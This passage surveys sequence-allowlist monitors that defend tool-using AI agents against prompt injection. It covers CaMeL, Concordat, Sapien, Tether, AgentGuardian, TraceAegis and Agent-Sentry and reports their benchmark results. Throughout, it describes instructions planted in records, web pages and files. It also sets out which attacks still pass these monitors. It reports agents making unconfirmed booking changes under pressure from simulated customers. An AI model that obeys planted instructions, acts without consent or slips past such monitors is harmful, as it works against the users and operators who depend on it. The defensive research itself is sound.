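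## Writing out the permitted sequences

The refund agent's imperative policy describes one route, and a regular expression can state it in a single line:

L⁺ · A · R · E

The raised plus means "one or more" and the dot means "followed by". The expression matches both the sequence L, A, R, E and the sequence L, L, L, A, R, E. It does not match any sequence with a second refund, an email before the refund, or a call that closes the case. A description like this is a sequence allowlist when it is used as a security policy. Such an allowlist can also be written as a state machine, a graph or a complete program, and these forms differ mainly in how much choice they leave to the model.

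### The prefix test

A monitor cannot simply check whether the trace matches the expression. After L, A the trace does not match, although the agent has done nothing wrong. The monitor instead checks whether the trace could still grow into a match. If P is the set of sequences that the expression matches and t is the trace so far, the test for a proposed call c is:

c may run after t if t · c · u is in P for some sequence u, which may be empty

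For the refund agent, the test gives these results:

| Trace so far | Calls that pass | Shortest way to finish after the call |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | L | A, R, E |
| One or more lookups | L or A | A, R, E after L; R, E after A |
| Lookups, A | R | E |
| Lookups, A, R | E | Nothing more |
| Lookups, A, R, E | None | – |

The prefix test is the same check as refusing any call that would leave the policy violated for good, and an automaton can perform it in the same way. However, the monitor refuses many more calls under the table than under the declarative policy. The table's five situations and the agent's five tools give 25 combinations, of which only five pass. In the automaton for the declarative policy, the three live states and the same five tools give 15 combinations, of which 14 pass.

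Each further service the agent offers therefore needs more text. A customer who only asks where a parcel is needs a lookup and an email, but the expression has no place for an email without a refund. With a plain + for "either ... or" and 1 for the empty sequence, a more generous policy is

L⁺ · (E + A · R · E) · (C + 1)

This permits an answer by email with or without a refund, and then allows the agent to close the case.

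### Fixed programs

The narrowest kind of sequence allowlist is a program that makes the calls itself. The best-known example is CaMeL, presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov et al., 2025). According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (Chow, Zhu et al., 2026), a language model in CaMeL turns the user's request into a program before the agent has any contact with outside data, and an interpreter then runs the program. *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow et al., 2026) reports that a second, quarantined model can process untrusted text and that the interpreter also enforces rules about where data may go.

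For the refund agent, such a program might be:

```
order = lookup(customer)
if approve(order.id, order.amount):
    refund(order.id, order.amount)
    email(customer, "Your refund is on its way.")
```

The program can produce only two traces: L, A, R, E if the approval succeeds, and L, A if it doesn't. Suppose the order record contains a planted instruction to refund a different account. The program treats the record as data, and no model reads it to choose the next call, so the instruction doesn't affect the sequence. There are also no refusals, because the policy and the worker are the same program. Tiffany and colleagues see this as CaMeL's limitation. The policy has to carry out the task itself, which they say restricts it to single-turn tasks.

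Some designs fix even more. In *SPA* (2026), the interpreter cannot extend, shorten or reorder the plan it runs, and the planner gets only one attempt per request, so it cannot keep revising a rejected plan until the checker accepts it.

A fixed program fails when its author has misunderstood a tool, which Chow and colleagues found happens often on websites. Their web agent, Baya, writes a Python program, tests it against simulated responses, and then runs it on the live site in a separate process. If the run fails, the model may rewrite the program up to three times, using the old program and an error message such as "Invalid filter field: category". It sees no product descriptions, reviews or other text from the site, because an attacker could use these to influence the rewrite.

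Chow and colleagues sort tasks by how much a program can settle in advance:

| Kind of task | Example | Can a fixed program do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code is enough | Put the highest-rated noise-cancelling headphones under $200 in the cart | Yes |
| A model must interpret text | Summarise a product's reviews | Yes, if that model cannot call tools |
| The data determines the steps | Find the email from my boss and do whatever it says | No |

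Piet and colleagues classified the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of shopping, forum and software-development websites. Assuming that every site offers a complete programming interface, they put 81% of the tasks in the first group, 19% in the second and none in the third. WebArena's tasks have fixed goals and checkable answers, so they may include a smaller share of open-ended requests than a personal assistant would receive.

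Chow and colleagues used 581 WebArena tasks to compare Baya with agents that choose one action at a time. They measured attack success on WASP, a benchmark of instructions planted in web pages.

| Agent | Tasks completed | Attack success | Latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baya | 77.8% | 0% | 327 s |
| Step-by-step agent with the same interface | 66.7% | 16.2% | 87 s |
| Step-by-step agent with a browser only | 55.1% | 25.5% | 60 s |

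The fixed program was safer and completed more tasks, but it took almost four times as long as the step-by-step agent with the same interface. Some of the gain in completed tasks may come from testing and repairing the code, which the other agents could not do.

The 0% refers only to attacks that add calls. A dishonest seller's review could still influence which headphones a model inside the program picks, and the program would then put the wrong pair in the cart while following the permitted sequence of calls. Chow and colleagues treat such attacks as out of scope.

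### State machines

A state machine lets the model choose among several calls at each point. Sikaroudi (2026), in *Concordat*, presents a Python library for building agents this way, with a refund agent as the main example:

| State | Permitted step | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| start | verify_identity | verified, or denied if the check fails |
| verified | propose_refund | awaiting_approval |
| awaiting_approval | A person decides | refunded or denied |

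The model can request the last step but cannot take it, so this agent can't approve its own refund. Concordat rejects an agent's definition if any state has no path to a final state. Because there are no dead ends, any step that the current state permits can still lead to a complete sequence, so the monitor can perform the prefix test by looking only at the current row of the table.

Concordat also checks agents that extend other agents. If a developer adds an instant_refund step to the child agent that leads directly to "refunded", the library reports that the parent agent reaches this state only through verification, a proposal and approval. This lets a team add steps to a shared refund procedure without accidentally creating a way to bypass it.

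Concordat offers the model only the tools permitted in the current state, rather than waiting for a wrong call and refusing it. In the first live run, the model treated an earlier result as unreliable because the tool that had produced it was no longer on its list. Sikaroudi then added an explanation to the prompt and listed the permitted next steps in each result.

The evaluation used the 50 airline tasks of τ-bench, whose policy requires the customer's explicit "yes" before any change to a booking. The protocol had only two states. Tools that change bookings were available if the customer's latest message contained "yes", "yep" or "yeah", and unavailable otherwise. To pressure the agent, simulated customers answered its first request for confirmation with "I already told you what I want, just do it and stop asking".

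| Model | Agent | Runs with an unconfirmed change | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Standard | 29 of 128 | 112 of 128 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Concordat | 0 of 128 | 105 of 128 |
| GPT-4.1 | Standard | 13 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
| GPT-4.1 | Concordat | 0 of 50 | 22 of 50 |

Neither difference in passed tasks is statistically significant. The zeros follow from the design, because the protocol and the measurement use the same test for a "yes". The standard agent's violations are more informative. In the first set of Haiku runs, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unconfirmed change still received full marks from τ-bench, which mainly checks the final state of the database.

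Concordat reads the customer's message directly, so the model cannot falsely report a confirmation, as it could with Agent-C's action_confirmed tool. But the keyword test is crude and, as Sikaroudi notes, would accept "yes, but not that one". One "yes" also unlocks all the booking tools until the customer's next message, whatever change the agent had described.

Other systems use graphs that give the model less freedom. In *HEXIS* (2026), each state does one piece of work, such as calling a tool or asking a model to pick a label from a fixed list. Ordinary software then takes the first outgoing edge whose condition is true, and every loop has a maximum number of rounds. *GraphFlow* (Morris, Valles and Hosseini Ghomi, 2026) describes a product that restricts agents mainly to choosing, filling in and launching workflow diagrams that people have approved. A prototype completed 97.08% of 8,728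 runs at three clinical sites, but it did not yet include the part meant to prove workflows correct.

In DRIFT, the model still proposes the calls. According to *Aligning Provenance with Authorization* (2026), DRIFT plans a minimal sequence of functions with a checklist for their parameters and validates each call during the run.

### Sapien's policy language

Sapien, from Google, permits many routes to the same goal but writes a new policy for every request. Its expressions use the operators introduced above (sequence, choice and repetition) and add a fourth, shuffle, written ∥. The expression e₁ ∥ e₂ permits the steps of both parts in any interleaving, as long as each part keeps its own order. For example,

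(read_inbox · send_email) ∥ (search_web · post_msg)

lets the agent search the web between reading the inbox and sending the email, but not send the email before reading the inbox.

Shuffle makes specifications much shorter. Two subtasks of two steps each can interleave in 6 ways, and five such subtasks can interleave in 113,400 ways. An author with only sequence and choice would have to spell out these orderings in some form. With shuffle, the monitor tracks progress in each subtask separately. Each subtask can have zero, one or two steps done, so five subtasks give 3⁵ = 243 combinations.

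Order alone would not stop the agent from refunding the wrong purchase, so Sapien's expressions can also store the record of a call in a variable and use it to check later arguments. The check, called a predicate, is a small Python function that returns true or false. In this notation, the refund policy could be:

```
(lookup@orders)+ . approve(order=PREDICATE(looked_up))@approval
                 . refund(order=PREDICATE(approved)) . email

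def looked_up(order):
    return any(o.args["order"] == order for o in orders)

def approved(order):
    return (approval.result == "approved"
            and order == approval.args["order"])
```

The @ sign stores a call's arguments and result. The lookup may repeat, so "orders" is a list of all the lookups so far. The agent can seek approval only for an order it has looked up, and it can refund only the approved order.

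The policy can leave the agent stuck, a flaw that is not visible in its plain version. If the approval tool returns "rejected", the only possible next call is the refund, which the predicate blocks, so the agent cannot even email the customer to explain. The prefix test does not prevent this, because the monitor allows the approval call before anyone knows its result. The author has to foresee the rejection and allow either a refund followed by an email or an email alone after the approval call.

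### Steps that the user has left to a document

Users sometimes make requests without specifying the tasks. If the user writes "Do the tasks on my TODO list at todo.io/bob", the permitted calls depend on a page that nobody has read yet. Sapien's policy for this request permits one call, which fetches that page. The policy's author leaves the later calls unspecified by using an operator called defer.

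After fetching the page, the agent has to call a special tool to fill the hole. Sapien passes the page's text to the policy generator as a new instruction and inserts the resulting policy where the hole was. In Tiffany and colleagues' example, the two tasks on the list are forwarding an invoice from Acme to the accounting department and emailing Alice a summary of a file. The new policy shuffles the two tasks and permits only two calls that send anything, each with a fixed recipient.

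Progent also queries a language model when new information arrives, but it does this after any tool result that might justify new rules. Sapien queries the model only at holes, which it places only where the user's request leaves part of the decision to an outside source.

Code cannot check whether the email to Alice is a faithful summary. For such cases, a predicate can ask a language model a yes-or-no question. The model receives only the file and the proposed email. An attacker who plants instructions in the file might get a false "yes", and the email could then have the wrong content. But the agent could still send only one email, and only to Alice, because the ordinary checks must also pass.

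### Two subtasks in one inbox

Tiffany and colleagues illustrate enforcement with a request that has two parts, forwarding Acme's invoice to accounting and replying to Bob's question. The policy is a shuffle of two branches:

- The invoice branch searches the inbox once and then forwards an email, which must be an Acme invoice found by that search.
- The reply branch searches the inbox once and then replies to an email, which must be Bob's question found by that search.

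The policy does not restrict the search terms, since the agent could reasonably look for "Acme" or for "invoice". When the agent searches, the monitor therefore cannot determine which branch the search belongs to. It tracks each possibility as a "configuration", which consists of the progress in each branch and the values of the variables.

| Step | Proposed call | Configurations after the call |
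|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search for "Bob" | (a) The invoice branch has the Bob results, and the reply branch has not started. (b) The reply branch has the Bob results, and the invoice branch has not started. |
| 2 | Search for "Acme" | (a) Invoice branch: Bob results. Reply branch: Acme results. (b) Invoice branch: Acme results. Reply branch: Bob results. |
| 3 | Forward email 9 | (b) only, with the invoice branch complete |
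| 4 | Reply to email 7 | (b) only, with both branches complete |

At step 3, the predicate checks that email 9 is among the invoice branch's results and is an Acme invoice. This is true in configuration (b) but not in (a), so the monitor allows the call and discards (a). At step 4, the monitor checks the reply against the Bob results in the remaining configuration. The monitor allows any call that at least one configuration permits and refuses the rest.

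A monitor can block legitimate work if it settles too early on which permission covers an action. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) describes permissions that an agent uses up and that are searched in a fixed order. If the first permission covers one deletion of B and the second covers one deletion of A, the agent can delete A and then B. Widening the first permission to cover either item makes this task impossible, because deleting A now uses up the first permission and the remaining one doesn't cover B. Sapien's method would keep both ways of accounting for the first deletion and still allow the second.

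Tracking every possible assignment of calls to subtasks can, in principle, take a lot of computation. If five subtasks all began with an unrestricted search, five searches would leave 120 configurations, one for each way of assigning the searches to the subtasks. In the tests by Tiffany and colleagues, however, the checks done by code took less than a millisecond per step.

The example also has a dead end. If the agent searches for "Bob" twice because the first results were unclear, it has used the one search allowed in each branch. If neither set of results contains an Acme invoice, the monitor blocks all forwarding and any further search. Allowing one or more searches in each branch would fix this.

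### Why the generator sees only the request and the tool descriptions

A language model writes each Sapien policy before the agent starts. It receives the user's prompt and the tool documentation, but no emails, web pages or files. It drafts a policy and then reviews the draft against a checklist.

Tiffany and colleagues keep untrusted text away from the model that writes the policy because they do not trust any language model to resist planted instructions. If an attacker's text reached that model, it could ask for a policy that permits the attack, and the monitor would then enforce that policy. Without such text, the model only has to translate the request correctly. They compare this arrangement to a conventional program that works out from its command line which privileges it needs, gives up the rest, and only then reads data from the network.

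The monitor reads untrusted data during the run, for instance when it compares a payment with a transaction record. That data can affect whether a call passes a check, but it cannot change the check itself.

Holes appear to break the rule, since they let the generator read a page from outside. The defence is that the user asked the agent to follow that page, so the page has the same standing as the prompt. Somebody who can edit the user's TODO list can add a harmful task without a special attack. The defence is reasonable for a private list but less so for a page that many people can edit, and the security tests count such cases as successful attacks.

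The generator also makes errors because it does not see the data. It has to predict what the tools will return, and a wrong prediction can block the user's own task.

### Testing policies against a hijacked agent

Most tests of agent security plant an instruction and count how often the agent obeys it. The result depends partly on how well the model resists, which makes it hard to judge the policy. Tiffany and colleagues avoid this by using a stricter standard. They assume that the agent is fully hijacked, that every yes-or-no question to a language model gets the answer the attacker wants, and that a hole filled from text the attacker could alter permits everything.

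They decide each case in up to four stages:

1. If the policy completely forbids a tool that the attack needs, the attack fails.
2. If the policy permits the attack sequence supplied with the benchmark, the attack succeeds. Only AgentDojo supplies such sequences.
3. An adversarial agent, Gemini 3.8 Flash, receives the policy and the goal and searches for a permitted sequence. If it finds one, the attack succeeds.
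4. The researchers judge the remaining cases themselves.

On AgentDojo, they paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same group, which gave 949 attacks. Toolathlon has no attacker goals, so they wrote one or two for each task. In one task, the user asks the agent to compile interview feedback, and the attacker wants to turn a rejection into a strong recommendation to hire. The table shows the share of attacks that each kind of policy ruled out. The Toolathlon figures come from 20 tasks with 40 attacks.

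| Model | AgentDojo, tool allowlist | AgentDojo, Sapien | Toolathlon, tool allowlist | Toolathlon, Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 86.4% | 93.4% | 30.0% | 67.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 93.2% | 35.0% | 77.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 86.8% | 95.2% | 30.0% | 62.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.8% | 94.8% | 22.5% | 85.0% |

With Gemini 3.8 Flash, they also ran the full Toolathlon set of 212 attacks. Sapien ruled out 64.6% and the tool allowlist 32.4%.

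The allowlist does well on AgentDojo because many attacks need a tool that the user's task does not. Tiffany and colleagues wrote the Toolathlon goals to use the same tools as the task. They did not test Sapien without its argument checks, so the effect of order alone is unknown.

### Attacks that the policies still permitted

Tiffany and colleagues sorted the attacks that Sapien did not rule out by cause:

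| Cause | AgentDojo | Toolathlon |
|---|---|---|
| The harm lies in the meaning of the content | 82.1% | 84% |
| The policy was looser than it could have been | 1.8% | 16% |
| The policy left reading unrestricted | 16.1% | – |

In most cases in the first group, the agent makes exactly the calls the user wanted but puts the wrong content in them. The altered interview summary is an example, since writing that file is the task. The group also includes cases where holes are filled from text that the attacker could change. One AgentDojo goal, which is only to make the agent output a certain sentence, accounts for 36% of the successful attacks on that benchmark. The agent can output the sentence in its final answer, which a call monitor does not check.

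The loose policies contained ordinary mistakes. Several of the Toolathlon policies specified the folder for a file but not the file's name, so an attacker could change other files in the same folder. One AgentDojo policy specified which scheduled payment the agent could edit but not the new recipient. Another misspelled a parameter, which left the real parameter unchecked. Comparing the policy with the tool's documentation would have caught the misspelling.

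Policies often deliberately leave reading unrestricted because the agent may need to explore before it finds the right document. The goal of one AgentDojo attack is only to make the agent visit a certain web address, which these policies allow. Restricting every read would stop this attack but might also break tasks that require browsing pages nobody could list in advance.

A vague request also leads to a loose policy. If the user asks the agent to "reply to Bob" and the inbox contains emails from two people named Bob, the policy permits a reply to either, and one may be an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that a future version could ask the user which Bob they mean before it writes the policy.

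### Legitimate tasks that failed

Without attacks, agents with Sapien completed one to five fewer of the 97 AgentDojo tasks than agents without a policy, depending on the model. Agents with a tool allowlist completed up to two fewer. On the 20 Toolathlon tasks, agents with Sapien succeeded in 43 of 80 runs across the four models, compared with 45 for agents without a policy. On all 108 Toolathlon tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash with Sapien performed within 4% of the same model without a policy.

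Most of the failures that Sapien caused go back to the generator's guesses about data it had not seen:

- A predicate expected the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's prompt, but the database had "London Luxury".
- A language model took a request to change a "standing order" for rent literally and rejected the change, because the system stored the rent as a one-time payment.
- A policy left out a tool for reading information that the agent turned out to need.

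Only the last of these is a missing step in the sequence. In the other two, the agent followed a sequence the author had foreseen but failed a check on the values.

A tool allowlist caused failures for a different reason. An allowlist that includes send_email permits any email to anyone, so the generator sometimes withheld the tool. In one AgentDojo task, a TODO list called for a reply and the allowlist blocked it. Sapien used a hole and later permitted an email only to the sender of the list. A more precise policy can therefore allow a call that a less precise one has to forbid.

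How well the agent recovers from a refusal depends on the task. The refusal identifies the argument that failed and includes the predicate's code.

| | Toolathlon, Gemini 3.8 Flash | AgentDojo, four models |
|---|---|---|
| Task runs | 108 | 388 |
| Refused calls | 233 | 54 |
| Recovery | 84% resolved within one retry | 31% followed by a permitted call |

On AgentDojo, the agent failed 11 of the 20 tasks in which a call was refused. The refused call was usually the one that completed the task, such as changing the amount of a payment, and there was no other way to do it. The agent then repeated the call or gave up.

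Writing the policy took an average of 148 seconds on Toolathlon, where the whole task took 679 seconds with Sapien, 577 with an allowlist and 548 without a policy. On AgentDojo, where tasks are short, the average time was 12 to 62 seconds without a policy and 66 to 144 seconds with Sapien. Filling a hole took another 74 to 196 seconds.

The agent recovers some of this time on long tasks because it can read its own policy. On the Toolathlon tasks that succeeded both with and without Sapien, the policy reduced the agent's calls to its model by 19.9%. Tiffany and colleagues think the policy's stages guide the agent through the task. The short AgentDojo tasks showed no such reduction.

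### Tools that do too much or too little

A policy can be only as precise as the tools it refers to. A monitor can check a call to send_money(recipient, amount) from its arguments alone, but the argument to run_python(source) is a program, and no simple predicate can establish what an arbitrary program will do. Requiring the sequence "read the file, run Python, send the email" does little to restrict the agent if the Python step can send emails of its own.

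In their Toolathlon tests, Tiffany and colleagues therefore blocked the tool for running Python in every condition, including the one without a policy, although a few tasks would otherwise have used it. They kept the command-line tool, but Sapien's policies had to limit which commands it could run, for instance to the text-search program grep. The results apply to agents with mostly narrow tools. A coding agent that does nearly all its work in a command line would be much harder to restrict this way.

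Web browsers pose the opposite problem, because their basic actions are small and what each one does depends on the page. Piet and colleagues point out that a click at the same position can open a product, submit a purchase or delete an item, so "click, type, click" is useless as a policy. They propose that websites offer named operations with documented effects. Baya's researchers built these operations by hand for each of its sites, because the sites' own interfaces were incomplete. The forum's interface, for example, has 16 operations, which are enough for only 33% of its benchmark tasks and do not include voting or replying.

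*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) checks command lines by observing what each command does instead of analysing its text. A monitor runs the command on a temporary copy of the file system, records its requests to the operating system, and holds back its network traffic. It reduces these records to a short list of actions such as "read", "copy" and "upload". If the policy permits all of them, the monitor makes the file changes permanent and releases the traffic. Otherwise it discards both.

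This gives a policy meaningful events to refer to. In one example, an agent runs the same upload command twice. The first upload is harmless, but the agent then copies a confidential inventory into the file, and the monitor blocks the second upload. Tether's rules allow any action they do not mention, so they are closer to the declarative form, but a sequence allowlist could use the same list of actions.

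Tether can only approximate how data flows inside a command. If a script reads one file and then writes another, Tether treats the second as containing data from the first, which can cause false alarms. In tests on two collections of coding tasks, it blocked all the attacks it could observe and raised false alarms on 2.3% and 5.0% of the harmless runs. These figures exclude attacks whose harm lay only in the meaning of the content, and runs that involved databases or background programs, which Tether cannot track in detail.

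## Learning the permitted sequences from past runs

Anyone who writes a sequence allowlist by hand has to foresee every acceptable way of doing the task. That is realistic for one refund procedure, but not for an agent with dozens of tools whose model may do the task differently each time. Sapien instead has a language model write a new policy for every request. Another approach is to record the agent doing ordinary work and permit the tool-call sequences it used.

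Security researchers first learned permitted sequences from past runs of conventional programs. In *A Sense of Self for Unix Processes* (1996), Forrest and colleagues recorded Unix programs' system calls, which are requests to the operating system to, for example, open a file or start a process. They moved a short window along each recording and stored which calls followed which inside it. They treated a later run with many unfamiliar combinations as a possible intrusion. A rare but legitimate action could raise a false alarm if it had not occurred during recording.

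Wagner and Dean avoided this problem in *Intrusion Detection via Static Analysis* (2001) by deriving the permitted sequences from a program's source code. Their analysis covered every order of system calls the code could produce, so a program running as written would not set off an alarm. The same analysis of an agent's harness would be no stricter than a tool allowlist, because the harness runs whichever tool the language model calls. The order of calls comes from the language model, and recording its runs is the practical way to find out which orders it usually produces. Later research on system calls found that attackers can arrange harmful behaviour to fit a learned profile.

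### A graph from three refund runs

Suppose the company records three proper runs of the refund agent:

1. L, A, R, E: an ordinary refund.
2. L, A, L, R, E: the agent checks the order again before sending the money.
3. L, E, C: the customer only wants to know where a parcel is.

The simplest policy to learn from these is a graph of observed next calls:

| Previous call | Observed next |
|---|---|
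| None | L |
| L | A, R or E |
| A | L or R |
| R | E |
| E | C, or the run ends |
| C | The run ends |

The monitor allows a call if the graph lists it after the previous one. This permits some useful sequences that nobody recorded, such as L, A, R, E, C, in which the agent closes the case after a refund. But the policy over-generalises, because it also permits L, R, E, a refund without approval, although all three recordings were proper. The step from L to R comes from run 2, where the approval came before the second lookup, but the graph keeps no history beyond the latest call.

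It also under-generalises. If the approval tool returns a rejection, the agent should email the customer to explain, which gives the sequence L, A, E. The monitor blocks the email because none of the recorded runs included a rejection. The two rules of the declarative refund policy handle both cases correctly.

A longer memory removes the first error. If the monitor stores the full sequence of calls that preceded each call in the recorded runs, R may follow only the sequences L, A and L, A, L, so the monitor blocks the unapproved refund. But C may then follow only the sequence L, E, so the agent can no longer close a case after a refund. With full memory and no other generalisation, the policy permits only the three recorded runs. More recordings would reduce the false blocks under either method, but the next-call graph would still permit the unapproved refund, because new runs can add steps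 to the graph but cannot remove the step from L to R.

### AgentGuardian's graphs and argument limits

*AGENTGUARDIAN* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) learns a policy for each tool from a "staging" period in which users give the agent only valid tasks. The policy combines a control-flow graph, which specifies the order of calls, with limits on each call's arguments and circumstances. If a call violates either, AgentGuardian raises an alert and reports the violation to the model, and in critical cases it can stop the agent.

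The graph records more of the preceding calls than the next-call graph above. For each tool, it lists the sequences that may come before the call, termed "required leading contexts", and the actions that may come next. In the published example, a research agent lists the files in a directory, reads one or more of them, and then searches the web one or more times, with the repeatable steps marked in the graph.

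This graph permits a web search only after the agent has read a file. The application makes the folder of files optional, so a user might supply only a topic. Enforcing the graph literally would then block the search unless the agent first listed and read files it didn't need.

To learn the argument limits, AgentGuardian converts each recorded call into a list of numbers that represents its text and measurements, and groups similar calls. Each group gets a range for measurements such as processing time and a regular expression for the text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 merges the draft expressions into a shorter set. One of the resulting policies lets the research agent read files only between 07:33 and 20:25, because those were the earliest and latest times in the recordings. Its pattern for file names is

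`\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt`

The vertical bars in this pattern separate alternatives, and the last alternative matches any string without spaces, so the two narrower ones before it have no effect. The pattern therefore accepts `./HR/salaries.txt`, although Abaev and colleagues say it limits the agent to text files in the Cars and AI folders.

Abaev and colleagues tested a research assistant and an IT support agent, both of which use GPT-4.1. For each application, they learned a policy from 60 benign runs and tested it on 40 other benign runs and 10 misleading ones.

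| Application | Misleading runs accepted | Benign runs wrongly rejected | Benign runs in which the model made an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research assistant | 0 of 10 | 5 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| IT support | 2 of 10 | 3 of 40 | 2 of 40 |

The overall false rejection rate was 10%. Four of the eight false rejections came from unusually long inputs or processing times, and the other four from sequences missing from the recordings. The last column contains runs in which the model invented a file name or proposed an irrelevant tool. Abaev and colleagues count these separately because AgentGuardian was right to flag them. With these runs included, AgentGuardian flagged 14 of the 80 harmless requests users made, or 17.5%.

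The overall miss rate was also 10%, but with only 20 misleading runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 1% to 32%. The published examples of misleading inputs include an email address with two @ signs, a Windows system folder and requests to run administrator commands. Argument checks could catch at least some of these without using the order of calls. Abaev and colleagues did not test the policies with the graph switched off, so the graph's contribution is unknown. They also used their own scenarios instead of a standard benchmark and did not test against an attacker who knew the policy.

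### Small units for tasks with a variable order

Full contexts suit agents that follow a fixed procedure. *TRACEAEGIS* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) points out that other tasks have parts that can come in any order. Its example is a hospital agent that directs patients to departments. For a patient with ankle pain and psychological distress, the agent may consult orthopaedics and psychiatry in either order.

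TraceAegis breaks each recorded run into smaller units. An algorithm first gives each tool a level based on the earliest position where it appears in any recorded run. It then lowers levels until no recorded run goes from a later level back to an earlier one. Tools on the same level are treated as interchangeable, and each unit takes one tool from each level the run reaches. For the hospital agent, the run "get keywords, recommend departments, orthopaedics, psychiatry" becomes two units, one ending in orthopaedics and the other in psychiatry. A new run passes the structural check if all its units have appeared before, whatever the order of the departments.

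A language model also summarises when each unit is appropriate, for example that knee or arm pain leads to orthopaedics, and later checks new runs against these conditions. This second check can find a run that sends a patient with back pain to psychiatry, even if the run follows a familiar sequence.

Applied to the three refund runs, the algorithm puts L and A on the first level, because run 2 contains a lookup after an approval. R and E share the second level, because run 3 has an email directly after a lookup, and C is on the third. The units are L→R, L→E, A→R, A→E and L→E→C. Here is how the three ways of learning from the same recordings treat some new sequences:

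| New sequence | Should the monitor permit it? | Next-call graph | Full contexts | TraceAegis units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L, R, E (no approval) | No | Permits | Refuses | Permits |
| L, A, R, R, E (one approval, two refunds) | No | Refuses | Refuses | Permits |
| L, A, E (approval rejected, customer informed) | Yes | Refuses | Refuses | Permits |
| L, A, R, E, C (case closed after refund) | Yes | Permits | Refuses | Refuses |

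The unapproved refund passes TraceAegis's structural check because it splits into L→R and L→E, which both appear in the recordings. The check on conditions would probably not catch it either, because it derives conditions from the calls within a unit, and L→R contains no approval. The duplicate refund passes because repeated calls on one level produce the same units. Splitting runs into units works well when the tools on a level are independent, like the hospital departments, but three recordings are enough to make an approval and a lookup appear independent.

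Liu and colleagues tested TraceAegis on a hospital agent and a procurement agent. For each agent, they created 1,300 benign runs and 300 abnormal ones. Half of the abnormal runs had unfamiliar sequences, and the other half had familiar sequences but wrong contents. With the two best language models, TraceAegis detected 93% to 97% of the abnormal runs. The published precision, recall and accuracy imply that the test set had about 300 benign runs and that 3% to 8% of them raised false alarms. With the smaller model Gemma-3-27B, the same calculation gives false alarms on 36% of the hospital agent's benign runs.

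Removing the units lowered the hospital agent's F1 score from 0.965 to 0.756 with DeepSeek-V3, and from 0.948 to 0.499 with GPT-OSS-120B. The test is favourable to this kind of detector because half of the abnormal runs were, by definition, sequences that did not occur in normal operation, which is what the structural check looks for.

In a second test, a company's internal red team tried to disrupt an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. One attack hid an instruction in a configuration file to make the agent write its report before verifying its findings. TraceAegis detected 132 of the 140 disruptions. Liu and colleagues give no false alarm rate for this test. Because TraceAegis examines whole recorded runs, these figures measure how well it detects abnormal runs, not whether it could stop them before the harmful call.

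TraceAegis did much worse in one independent comparison. *SKYNET* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a competing detector, Skynet, and tests TraceAegis on three public collections of unsafe or failed runs. TraceAegis found 96.4% and 94.5% of the runs in two collections but only 34.6% in the third, ATBench, with false alarms on 3.4% of benign runs. The benign runs came from different datasets than the abnormal ones, so a detector could score well partly by recognising the dataset. Skynet had the same advantage but still found only 74% of ATBench's indirect prompt injections (instructions planted in data the agent reads), which the paper attributes to those runs closely resembling normal ones.

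### Agent-Sentry and the sources of arguments

An attack can follow a familiar sequence of calls but take an argument from an unfamiliar source. *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) therefore learns from provenance graphs, which link each argument to the user's prompt or the earlier call that supplied it. If the agent normally sends refunds to account numbers from the company's records, a refund to an account number from an incoming email stands out even when the order of calls is the same.

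Agent-Sentry checks each call that changes something in up to three layers:

- A classifier compares the call's position, preceding calls and sources with past runs. It allows the call, blocks it or passes it on.
- A list of known values allows the call if its sensitive arguments, such as recipients and account numbers, are familiar and come from trusted sources. Otherwise the call goes to the last layer.
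- A language model judges whether the call serves the user's request. It reads the request, recent calls and short excerpts from the sources.

Unlike the other two systems, Agent-Sentry learns from labelled attacks as well as benign runs. One version of its classifier uses XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. The other uses combinations of eleven handwritten tests, such as whether the agent has ever performed this action directly after the previous one. This rule-based version blocks a call only if it triggers a combination of warnings that appeared in attacks and never in benign runs, and it allows all other calls. An unfamiliar pair of actions is therefore not enough to block a call, so this version handles order more like a declarative policy than like a sequence allowlist.

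The original AgentDojo and AgentDyn benchmarks yielded only 126 benign runs across seven agents, so Sequeira and colleagues had a language model generate more tasks for the same agents. This produced 3,299 benign runs and 2,081 successful attacks. They then replayed recorded runs through Agent-Sentry. Each cell in the table gives the share of benign runs allowed, followed by the share of attacks blocked.

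| Learned from | Tested on | XGBoost | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated tasks | Other generated tasks | 96.4%, 96.8% | 89.3%, 95.3% |
| Generated tasks | Original tasks | 64.4%, 90.9% | 79.1%, 95.0% |
| Original tasks | Other original tasks | 69.1%, 91.2% | 87.1%, 93.2% |
| Original tasks | The same runs | – | 95.1%, 94.3% |

The figures in the last row, which also appear in the paper's abstract, do not show how Agent-Sentry handles runs it has not seen. The second row is more informative for a company whose customers may phrase requests in new ways. In that test, the monitor interrupted 36% of benign runs with XGBoost and 21% with the rules, although the agents and tools were the same as in the first row. Users in the generated tasks usually state at least one sensitive value themselves, whereas users in the original tasks write requests such as "read payments.txt and pay the bill",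 so every value comes from a file, as it would in an attack. The original tasks also contained unfamiliar sequences of tools.

On the original tasks, Progent's handwritten policies allowed more benign runs than the learned rules did on unseen runs (93.7% versus 87.1%) but blocked fewer attacks (88.4% versus 93.2%). On the generated tasks, Progent blocked 97.7% of attacks but allowed only 69.2% of benign runs. One reason is that a list of permitted addresses cannot handle an email address that is a legitimate recipient in some tasks and the attacker's target in others.

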